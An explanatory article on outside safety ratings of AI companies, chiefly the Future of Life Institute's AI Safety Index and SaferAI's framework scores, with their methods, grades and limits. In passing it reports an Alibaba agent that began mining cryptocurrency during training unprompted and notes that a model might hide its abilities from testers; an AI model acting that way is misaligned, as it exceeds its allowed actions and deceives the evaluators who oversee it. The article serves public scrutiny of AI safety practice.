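# External ratings of AI companies' safety practices and how they relate to capability

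## What a safety rating of an AI company is

A safety rating, or scorecard, of an AI company is a grade or score that an outside body gives the company for its safety practices. It covers how the company looks for dangerous abilities in its models, which safeguards it uses, who can stop a release, how much of this it makes public, and similar matters. The best known are the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, and the risk-management ratings of SaferAI, a research organisation that takes its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each rater draws up a list of indicators, also called criteria, such as whether outsiders test a model before its release. It then gathers evidence on these indicators for every company and uses it to give each one an overall mark.

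Most ratings centre on frontier developers, the companies whose best models are among the most capable in existence or only a few months behind, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Raters usually include other companies too, so being rated does not mean that a company is at the frontier. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers those three as well as Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for SaferAI, scores twelve companies, including smaller developers such as Cohere and Naver.

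Outsiders grade AI companies on safety because they have few other ways to judge them. Companies do their safety work internally, largely at their own discretion, and the public learns of it mainly from what they choose to publish. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, point out that most people lack the expertise to evaluate these frameworks, so a company can make its policy seem better than it is ("safety washing"). They also hope that public grades will start a race to the top and help regulators learn to judge these policies, as they may one day have to. The Future of Life Institute says openly that its Index is meant to press companies through their reputations, because competition may reward profit over safety. Stelling and colleagues add that comparing companies makes it harder for one to call a measure impractical when a rival has already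 committed to it. They concede that the same pressure may also lead companies to make strong commitments mainly for show.

### Safety frameworks, model cards and the Seoul commitments

Raters study a company's safety framework more closely than any other document. The framework is the company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September.

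In its framework, a company names a capability that would make a model dangerous and sets a threshold for it. The company tests its models against the threshold, and if a model crosses it, certain safeguards become mandatory. One threshold in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's framework has two levels. The company may not release a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risk, and a model that reaches the "Critical" level must have safeguards in place while it is still under development. Most frameworks also include a pause commitment, a promise to stop developing or deploying a model if the company cannot keep the risk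 acceptable. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Each company decides what risk is acceptable because, as Alaga and colleagues note, no universal standard exists.

A model card, or system card, is a document a company publishes with a model to describe its abilities, its risks and the tests done on it. The card reports what the company did with one model, whereas the framework sets out what the company intends to do with all its frontier models. Stelling and colleagues leave cards out of their scoring for that reason, and because cards vary in depth even between models from the same company.

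Safety frameworks spread through the industry after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* announced that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also requires them to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risk below those thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, and companies may change their approach if they publicly explain the change. Twelve companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025. Stelling and colleagues name six signatories that had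 not, among them Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

### What the law now requires

Some of this is now required by law. California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes their duties. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework. All covered developers, regardless of revenue, must publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The large developers must also comply with their own frameworks or face fines of up to $1 million per violation,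 although Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what a violation would be. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

In the European Union, the duties come from the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) presents the Code as a voluntary way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. It lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral as signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not listed. Under that chapter, summarised in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company gives the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework and a report on each model before release. It also lets independent evaluators test the model, and goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable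 by criteria it has set and justified beforehand. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

Both systems require a company to have a policy but leave much of its content to the company. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Californian approach as trusting developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while giving government bodies the power to check. Two companies can fully comply with SB 53 and still have frameworks of very different strength, and a rating can show that difference.

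### Ratings, benchmarks, audits and certificates

A safety rating assesses a company, whereas a benchmark score measures how one model performs on a fixed set of tasks. The two can diverge, since a model may refuse every dangerous request in a test while its maker has no plan for a stronger successor, and a company with a careful policy may still release a model that misbehaves. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the Index scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

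An audit goes deeper than a rating. Alaga and colleagues describe it as an assessment by a third party with access to confidential information and key personnel. Raters have only published documents and, in some cases, answers to a questionnaire, which five of the eight companies returned for the December 2025 edition of the Index, Fortune (2025) reported. An early version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement in response to opposition, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, lists two newer California laws on auditing. One creates a voluntary scheme of state-approved auditors, and the other sets up a register of AI auditors, starting in 2029. Neither requires developers to be audited.

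In certification, a recognised body declares that a product or company has passed a stated standard, and often a company cannot sell without certification. A rating alone does not stop a company from selling. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all received an F in the summer 2026 Index, and the grade itself barred none of their models from the market.

### Promises, procedures, costly actions and outcomes

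The indicators in a rating can measure four different things, and a company may do well on some of them and badly on others.

Promises are the easiest to score because they are in writing. Stelling and colleagues give more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider", but they acknowledge that their method measures whether a commitment is present, not whether it is any good. A company could earn points for defining a threshold even if it set the threshold too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

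Procedures are what the company routinely does, such as testing models before release, bringing in outside evaluators or publishing model cards. They can fall short of the company's promises. Stelling and colleagues recount that xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. xAI would gain credit for that promise in a rating based on frameworks but lose credit in one based on model cards. Conversely, a company that has strong internal practices but publishes little about them will look worse than it is.

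Caution here means a company's willingness to accept setbacks, such as delays or lost sales, to lower the risk from its models. The best evidence of caution is that a company has accepted such setbacks. Writing a policy takes little sacrifice compared with holding back a finished product while a competitor sells one. Evidence of such sacrifices is scarce, because companies rarely face this choice and one that quietly delays a model may leave no public trace.

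People ultimately care about outcomes, meaning the harm a company's models cause, but outcomes are nearly useless as a measure for the gravest risks. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than a billion dollars in damage (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Such events are too rare to rank nine companies by, and a year without one could reflect luck as easily as care. Raters could learn more from lesser incidents, but under SB 53 the incident reports that California receives are exempt from the state's public records act, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

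Because raters work from documents, they mostly see promises and procedures. Alaga and colleagues separate three questions this leaves open: whether a framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company will follow it, and whether outsiders can verify either point.

### From the 2023 scoring to the current ratings

An early scoring of AI companies' safety policies took place in the weeks around the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK held in November 2023. On 27 October the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a list of 42 good practices in nine categories, and six companies released their safety policies the same day at its request. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues then compared the policies with the list. Fifteen researchers gave each company 2 points for a practice it met, 1 for a practice it may have met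 and 0 for one it did not meet, and at least two people checked every score. No company got more than 82% of the 84 possible points.

| Company | Score | Grade | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Controls and audits of training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | No published framework yet |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Referred to OpenAI's unfinished framework |
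| OpenAI | 74% | C | No published framework yet |
| Amazon | 58% | E | Reporting on models and sharing information |
| Meta | 48% | F | Security of model weights; preventing misuse |

The result depended heavily on what the companies had written. Anthropic did well partly because it alone had published a framework, about five weeks earlier, but it lost marks because it seems to have misread a question about training data as one about user data. Meta's low score had more to do with its actual practices, since it releases model weights for anyone to download and so gives up much of its control over misuse. All six companies met the practice of conducting safety research, which made Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suspect that the government had worded it too loosely. None met the practice of preparing for worst-case misuse, for example by being ready to withdraw a model quickly.

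The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much companies disclose, also first appeared in October 2023. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, who co-wrote the 2023 review, followed in 2024. SaferAI published its first ratings the same year, and the first AI Safety Index came out that December. SaferAI narrowed its method to frameworks alone in 2025. New editions of the AI Safety Index came out in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. Marks from different ratings are not directly comparable. Anthropic came first with 82% in the 2023 review, 34% in SaferAI's 2025 study and a C+ in the 2026 AI Safety Index, but these differences reflect how demanding each standard is more than any change at Anthropic.

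### Ratings and the capability frontier

Whether the higher-rated companies are also nearer the capability frontier matters for more than their reputations. The developer with the strongest model is likely to be the first to encounter a new dangerous ability, and it may have to decide what to do before rivals or regulators have seen anything like it. If the most careful companies have the most capable models, they will be the ones taking the riskiest steps.

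That reassurance holds only if a high rating shows caution. A large, well-staffed company could lead on capability and write the best policies yet be no more willing than its rivals to give up a release. There is already some reason to doubt that high ratings show caution. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta took the top four places in the July 2026 Index, but the reviewers found that all four had weakened or dropped earlier pause commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

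## The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index gives each company an overall letter grade, from A+ to F, and a separate grade in each of six areas of safety practice. The Future of Life Institute chooses the companies and collects the evidence, and a panel of outside experts assigns the grades. The institute published the fourth edition in July 2026, which was still the latest on its website in late August. It aims for two editions a year and published both earlier winter editions in December, so the next is due around the end of 2026.

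### Choosing the companies

The institute looks mainly for companies that have released the most capable models available, or that once did and still invest in new ones. For the 2026 edition, it used the 11 April 2026 rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. It also wants at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, and it tries to keep the same companies from one edition to the next.

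The Future of Life Institute selected nine companies, including Mistral, which was new to the index and the only European company. DeepSeek had no model near the top of the leaderboard in April, but the institute kept it for one more edition because it was still investing in very advanced AI. DeepSeek released its V4 model after the selection date, and reviewers later received evidence that covered it. Because the institute selects companies partly on capability, the nine do not represent AI developers as a whole, which limits what comparing safety grades with capability can show.

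The Future of Life Institute considered holding the leading companies to a higher standard when it prepared the first edition, the *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). It planned to give xAI and Z.ai a bonus of a third of a grade, because they were smaller companies and stronger models probably pose more risk. It dropped the bonus for simplicity and noted that the ranking would have been the same either way. The 2026 edition uses the same scale for every company, regardless of size.

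### Indicators and evidence

The 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six groups, which the institute calls domains.

| Domain | Indicators | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests of the company's leading model for dangerous capabilities, trials with human subjects, outside testing, rewards for finding flaws |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, watermarking, privacy, past incidents, military use |
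| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the published framework identifies, analyses, reduces and governs risk |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, monitoring of models in internal use, safety research |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing policies and the company's record with whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published instructions and rules for models, voluntary commitments, incident reports, positions on AI laws |

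The institute takes its framework indicators from SaferAI and some of its evidence on safety research from AI Lab Watch. The index's domains range from promises, in safety frameworks, to something close to outcomes, in current harms. The risk assessment domain covers only tests that a company has carried out, and the current harms domain includes how models behaved and the damage they reportedly did. None of the 37 indicators directly measures whether a company has given up a release or a sale to reduce risk.

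Staff at the Future of Life Institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026, including model cards, research papers, company policies, interviews with executives and news reports. On 20 April they sent each company a survey of 35 questions on matters that companies seldom publish. Sixteen of the questions concern whistleblowing, and others ask who tested a model before release and how the company uses its models internally. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Answering the survey counts as an indicator under information sharing, so a company that declines loses credit there and leaves the reviewers with less evidence for other indicators.

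The staff then put everything into grading sheets, with a column for each company, and sent them to the reviewers. The sheets also explain the relevant parts of the EU's Code of Practice, American state laws and Chinese regulation. China relies more on binding rules and government standards than on voluntary company policies, and the institute did not want reviewers to mistake that difference for neglect.

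### What the reviewers saw

One indicator covers whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities before release. For biological and chemical weapons, the Future of Life Institute lists several tests that Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4.7. Nine biology experts and two chemistry experts tested what help the model could give with known weapons. Anthropic also tested it on long virology tasks and on whether it could help someone get dangerous DNA orders past screening. The company concluded that the model needed strong safeguards but fell short of its threshold for help with novel weapons. xAI reported Grok 4.1's scores on tests of laboratory and chemical knowledge, but did not state in the model card what level of risk they implied. The institute's staff found no mention of such tests for DeepSeek's V4 or Mistral Large 3. In the risk assessment domain as a whole, Anthropic received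 a C+, xAI a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral an F.

Another indicator covers external testing before release. Z.ai answered that it had commissioned no outside tests, while OpenAI named five organisations that had tested GPT-5.5, including the British and American government institutes for AI testing. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers could get a version of a model without its usual refusals and had continuous access for at most two to three weeks. It added that testers need its approval to publish pre-release findings, and that they finished only after its own staff had begun using the model widely. Such disclosure gives the panel more to criticise as well as more to praise, and the reviewers criticised OpenAI for the late timing it had disclosed.

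Two of the six risk assessment indicators did not distinguish between the companies. One covers human uplift trials, which measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with a model's help than without it. No company reported one for the model under review, although Anthropic had run such trials on Claude Opus 4.6, and an outside laboratory had included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in one. The other covers checks by independent experts of a company's own safety evaluations, and the staff found none at any of the nine companies. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, but the auditor will examine whether they comply with the law's rules on safety frameworks.

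The evidence includes scores from HELM Safety, a set of five tests from Stanford University that measure such things as whether a model resists attempts to get around its safeguards and whether it shows social bias. On a scale from 0 to 1, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max scored 0.98, GPT-5.5 scored 0.97, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.96 and Mistral Large 3 scored 0.67. Alibaba still received a C- for current harms, compared with a B- for Anthropic, because reviewers also consider incidents, privacy and other benchmarks. Meta's Muse Spark had no results on any of the four benchmark collections in that domain, so the reviewers graded Meta without them.

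The HELM averages also treat very low scores on the social bias test inconsistently. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.00 on this test, but its average of 0.87 is correct only if that score is left out. Including it would lower the average to 0.70. A zero on a multiple-choice test is worse than guessing and probably results from a technical fault, so there may be a good reason to exclude it. But Mistral's average includes its score of 0.14 on the same test.

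### Incidents and military use

In 2026 the institute added two indicators to the current harms domain, one of which covers serious incidents and how the company responded. The sheets describe lawsuits alleging that chatbots from OpenAI and Google contributed to suicides, and an Alibaba agent that began mining cryptocurrency during training without being told to. For xAI, they include researchers' estimate that Grok created about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, around 23,000 of them depicting children. Many of the entries are allegations that no court has ruled on.

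The second addition, Military Use of AI, covers what a company supplies to armed forces and which policies and safeguards govern that work. The Future of Life Institute included an indicator on military and intelligence applications under governance in the 2024 edition but later dropped it. The institute warns reviewers that some of the evidence comes from official contracts and company announcements, and some from press reports that the companies dispute.

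Anthropic's entry shows how hard this indicator is to grade. In November 2024 the company announced a partnership with Palantir and Amazon to bring its models to American defence and intelligence agencies, and in June 2025 it launched versions of Claude for national security work. It later refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. Press reports have suggested that the US military may have used Claude in targeting a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied this, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used Claude.

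The reviewers praised Anthropic's limits on surveillance and criticised its "questionable military engagements". According to the Future of Life Institute, they explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, even though OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also reversed earlier bans and xAI had promised to serve the military "without ideological constraints". The indicator therefore nominally covers all nine companies but seems to have affected their grades unevenly.

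### From letters to scores

Seven experts volunteered to grade the 2026 edition. Most are professors of computer science or machine learning, such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and the others work on AI policy. Each expert grades only the domains that match their expertise. They give each company one letter grade per domain and decide for themselves how much each indicator should count.

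The reviewers grade against written standards, so in principle every company could get an A. In risk assessment, an A requires comprehensive testing with independent review. A C means partial testing with little outside input and serious harms mostly under control, and an F means no credible assessment.

The institute converts the letter grades into points as American universities do. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0, while a plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. It averages the reviewers' points in each domain and then averages the six domains with equal weight. The four indicators on existential safety therefore count as much together as the ten on information sharing.

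The 2024 edition included the numerical score for each domain, so readers can check the sum. Anthropic's overall score was

(2.67 + 2.83 + 1.67 + 1.57 + 2.42 + 1.63) / 6 = 12.79 / 6 = 2.13.

That score earned a C, since a C starts at 2.0 and a C+ at 2.3. The institute always rounds down to the nearest grade, so Anthropic's 1.67 for its safety framework became a D+, although it was only 0.03 short of a C-. The same calculation gives the published totals for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, and comes within 0.02 of those for Z.ai and Meta.

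For 2026 the Future of Life Institute reports the domains only as letters:

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
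| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Anthropic's six domain grades are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3 points, which average 2.55. Its published score is higher, at 2.66, because each grade's point value is the bottom of the range of scores that receive that grade. If all six scores were at the top of their ranges, they would average just under 2.90. The gap is larger at the lower end of the scale. Mistral's five Fs and one D- would average 0.12, but its published score is 0.33, so some reviewers must have given it better than an F in domains where its final grade was F.

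Letter grades can also make small differences look large. OpenAI's score fell by only 0.03 between December 2025 and July 2026, from 2.31 to 2.28, but its grade fell from C+ to C. If all seven reviewers had graded a domain and one of them had given OpenAI a full letter more, its score in that domain would have risen by a seventh of a point and its overall score by about 0.02, roughly enough to restore the C+. xAI missed a D- by 0.05 and scored closer to Z.ai than to Mistral, but it shares an F with Mistral because that grade covers everything from 0 to 0.7.

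The top three companies score clearly higher than the rest. Google DeepMind, in third place, is 0.69 points ahead of Meta, the widest gap between any two neighbours in the ranking. The 0.01-point gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is too small to be meaningful.

### Why the companies scored as they did

Much of Anthropic's lead comes from governance and information sharing. It is the only company that publishes both a specification of how its models should behave and their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute gave both companies a C+ in risk assessment but puts OpenAI slightly ahead because OpenAI tests for a wider range of dangers and works with more outside testers.

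The reviewers found weaknesses in even the better safety frameworks. Companies seldom quantify the level of risk that would trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release against its executives' wishes. The reviewers also objected that several companies had weakened their pause commitments. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral still have not published a framework.

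The companies scored worst on existential safety. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a D+, and six of the nine companies got an F. The reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at the top three companies, which scored higher only because they do more relevant research and support more work by outsiders. One reviewer objected to relying on interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, because finding a problem does not prevent it.

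Reviewers considered companies' conduct as well as their policies. They thought Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticise the company. They also noted complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind. The Index relies on journalists, courts or former employees to make such cases public.

### Four editions

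Scores rose sharply after the first edition, especially OpenAI's, but the top scores have changed much less since December 2025. The table combines the Future of Life Institute's figures for 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
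| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not rated | not rated | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | not rated | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | not rated | not rated | not rated | 0.33 (F) |
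| *Indicators* | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| *Survey answers* | 2 of 6 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |

The rise after the first edition is hard to interpret because the institute changed so much at once. It cut the indicators from 42 to 33, dropping carbon offsets among others, and shortened the survey from 85 questions to 34. OpenAI, which had refused to take part in 2024, answered the new survey. The later editions are more alike. In 2026 the institute kept all 35 indicators from December 2025 and added two, and six of the seven reviewers had served on the previous panel.

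The survey has also become easier to compare. Cumming (2025) announced the December 2025 edition in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* and called the answers from five companies a win for transparency. But taking part does not guarantee a better score. Anthropic's score rose only 0.03 when it first completed the survey, and Z.ai's has moved up and down even though it has answered every time.

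### Meta's rise and xAI's fall

Meta came last of six companies in 2024 and fourth of nine in July 2026. Its score rose by 0.22 between the last two editions, with better grades in risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. The two new indicators do not explain the rise, since they belong to the current harms category, where Meta fell from a D+ to a D-. Reviewers in that category cited a jury's decision against Meta over child safety, which led to $375 million in penalties.

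Some of the improvement came from Meta's own actions. It published a long safety report on Muse Spark, which included tests for loss of control and for whether the model could help with chemical and biological weapons or cyberattacks, and it added detail to its framework on how harm might occur. It also completed the survey for the first time, which earned it credit under information sharing and gave reviewers more evidence on whistleblowing. Meta's score of 1.32 would have placed it fourth even if xAI and Z.ai had kept their December scores.

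xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh, losing 0.52 overall, or about 3.1 points across the six domains. Grok's sexualised images are the obvious explanation, but they can account for only a small part of the fall. xAI already had an F for current harms in December, so its score in that domain was below 0.7 and could not fall by more than that. Most of the loss came from other domains, especially governance, where it went from a D to an F, and information sharing, where it went from a C to a D.

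These are also the domains where the survey matters most, and xAI did not answer it in 2026 after doing so for every earlier edition. But the missing answers cannot fully explain the decline either. Z.ai answered both times and still fell from a D to an F in governance. DeepSeek answered neither time, yet its overall score fell by 0.55, slightly more than xAI's. In risk assessment, grades fell at six of the eight companies that appeared in both editions, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which both went from a B to a C+. The reviewers may have become stricter or expected more from newer models.

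With the new indicators, grades for current harms rose for Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, fell for Meta and DeepSeek, and stayed the same for Google DeepMind and xAI. Without the individual grades, outsiders cannot tell how much of any change came from the new indicators, from company conduct or from the panel. Meta made identifiable improvements that support the rise in its overall score. The fall in xAI's overall score is weaker evidence that its practices got worse, because the score changed so little in response to the company's most serious known failure and because similar companies' scores also fell.

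### The limits the institute acknowledges

The Future of Life Institute says it relies mainly on what companies choose to disclose, so it often cannot tell poor practice from poor transparency. It cannot verify most company claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It leaves out some important practices, such as spending to protect model weights from theft, because companies rarely publish this information. Safety culture is also hard to observe from outside.

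The institute regards the current harms domain as especially incomplete because benchmarks do not capture effects such as self-harm, loss of independent thinking or concentration of power. It treats a good benchmark score as a minimum. It also admits that letting experts weigh the indicators makes use of their judgement but means that two experts may weigh the same evidence differently. The institute keeps individual grades confidential to encourage candour, so readers see an average without knowing how far the reviewers disagreed.

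The 2026 report also contains inconsistencies that the institute does not list. One passage gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but the score table has a C. Another implies that the best grade for existential safety is a C-, but the table has a D+. The summary praises Meta for offering rewards to people who find catastrophic risks, but the grading sheet describes a programme limited to privacy and security flaws. The sheets also include a survey answer under Alibaba Cloud, which did not return the survey. These inconsistencies are unlikely to change the order of the leading companies, but the reviewers worked from these sheets, so a misplaced answer could affect a close result such as the one between Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai.

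The evidence also goes out of date quickly. The Future of Life Institute notes that the 2026 grades cover nothing after 3 June, so they cannot reflect how a company handled a later model.

### A rater that also campaigns

The institute is an advocate as well as a rater, and its views could influence the results. When it published the July 2025 edition, its president, Max Tegmark, called legally binding standards the only solution. A year later he said AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", as Axios reported. The institute also attacked a White House order against state AI laws in *Wrapping up 2025*, the newsletter that carried the December 2025 scorecard.

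Some of the indicators reflect the same agenda. One is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. Another is the company's position on AI safety laws. A company could reasonably oppose a ban or a particular bill and still manage its own models carefully, but it would lose credit on these indicators.

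The institute responds that its own staff do not decide the grades. It selects reviewers who have relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest, and it publishes the evidence they use. Publishing the evidence is a good safeguard against factual errors, since a company can find and challenge them. The response is less complete on the choice of indicators and reviewers, which the institute still controls. Reviewers who are independent of AI companies may also have strong views on AI policy. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and another, David Krueger, initiated a well-known public statement on the risk from AI.

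The institute's priorities probably have little effect on the ranking. If reviewers gave equal weight to all ten indicators on information sharing, the difference between an A and an F on the superintelligence statement would change a company's overall score by about 0.07. That could alter OpenAI's letter grade or swap Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but it could not change the order of the top four. The existential safety domain, which reflects the institute's main concern, affects scores more, lowering every company's average. Without that domain, Anthropic's score would rise from 2.66 to about 2.9, but the companies would stay in the same order, except perhaps for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

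## SaferAI's ratings of published safety frameworks

SaferAI scores only the text of a company's published safety framework. It uses 65 criteria, while the AI Safety Index has four indicators on frameworks. Stelling and colleagues applied SaferAI's criteria to the twelve companies that published frameworks after the Seoul summit. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

### A standard from older industries

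The criteria come from a model of good risk management that SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, and colleagues published in 2025. They combined established practice in aviation, nuclear power and banking with newer practice at AI companies. The model has four dimensions, and each counts for a quarter of a company's score:

- Risk identification: the company classifies known risks, searches for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to actual harm, which is called risk modelling.
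- Risk analysis and evaluation: it states how much risk it will accept and sets measurable thresholds to stay within that limit.
- Risk treatment: it specifies its protections in advance. These include security against theft of the model, safeguards against misuse and, if those are not enough, positive evidence that the model is safe. It also keeps checking that they work.
- Risk governance: it lays down who makes decisions, who checks them and what it tells outsiders.

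Older industries developed such practices gradually, by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues doubt that AI developers can do the same, because some accidents could be irreversible, dangerous abilities may appear before safeguards exist, and a model might hide its abilities from testers. They therefore want companies to decide in advance what they will do, and many of the criteria reward this.

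SaferAI describes its standard as aspirational. Anthropic's score of 34% means that its framework contains roughly a third of what SaferAI would expect from a mature high-risk industry, not that Anthropic does a third of what a competent AI company would do.

### Risk tolerance and if-then thresholds

Risk tolerance is the most risk a company is willing to accept, expressed as the probability and severity of a harm. A company usually cannot measure that risk directly, so it needs measurable proxies. Key risk indicators (KRIs) are proxies for the level of risk, and key control indicators (KCIs) are proxies for how well the safeguards work. The company sets a threshold for each, and if a model reaches the KRI threshold, the safeguards must reach the KCI threshold.

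In a hypothetical example, a company accepts at most a 1-in-1,000 chance per year that its model helps someone carry out a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. Its KRI is the model's score on a virology test, with a threshold of 50%. Its KCI is the share of dangerous requests that the safeguards block when experts try to get around them, with a threshold of 99%. If the model scores 50% or more, the safeguards must block at least 99% of these requests, or the company pauses development or deployment until they do.

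The company also has to show that 99% is enough. Suppose it estimates that a model at the KRI threshold would create a 2% yearly chance of such an attack without safeguards, and that this chance falls in proportion to the requests blocked. The remaining risk is then

2% × (1 − 0.99) = 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000.

This is a fifth of the risk the company will accept, which leaves a safety margin. Blocking only 95% of requests would raise the risk to 0.1%, exactly the company's limit.

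The 2% is the weak point because nobody has a record of AI-assisted attacks from which to calculate it. The most demanding part of the standard therefore requires companies to produce a kind of estimate that researchers, including SaferAI's own, are still working out how to make. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews five research traditions and draws on a workshop with 22 experts to set out the open questions. Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on SaferAI's scoring.

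SaferAI still gives some credit for a tolerance described only in words, such as a scenario the company would not accept. It gives more credit if the company adds a probability, and still more for a fully numerical tolerance that multiplies probability by severity. In the example above, the tolerance would be 0.001 × 1,000, or one expected death per year.

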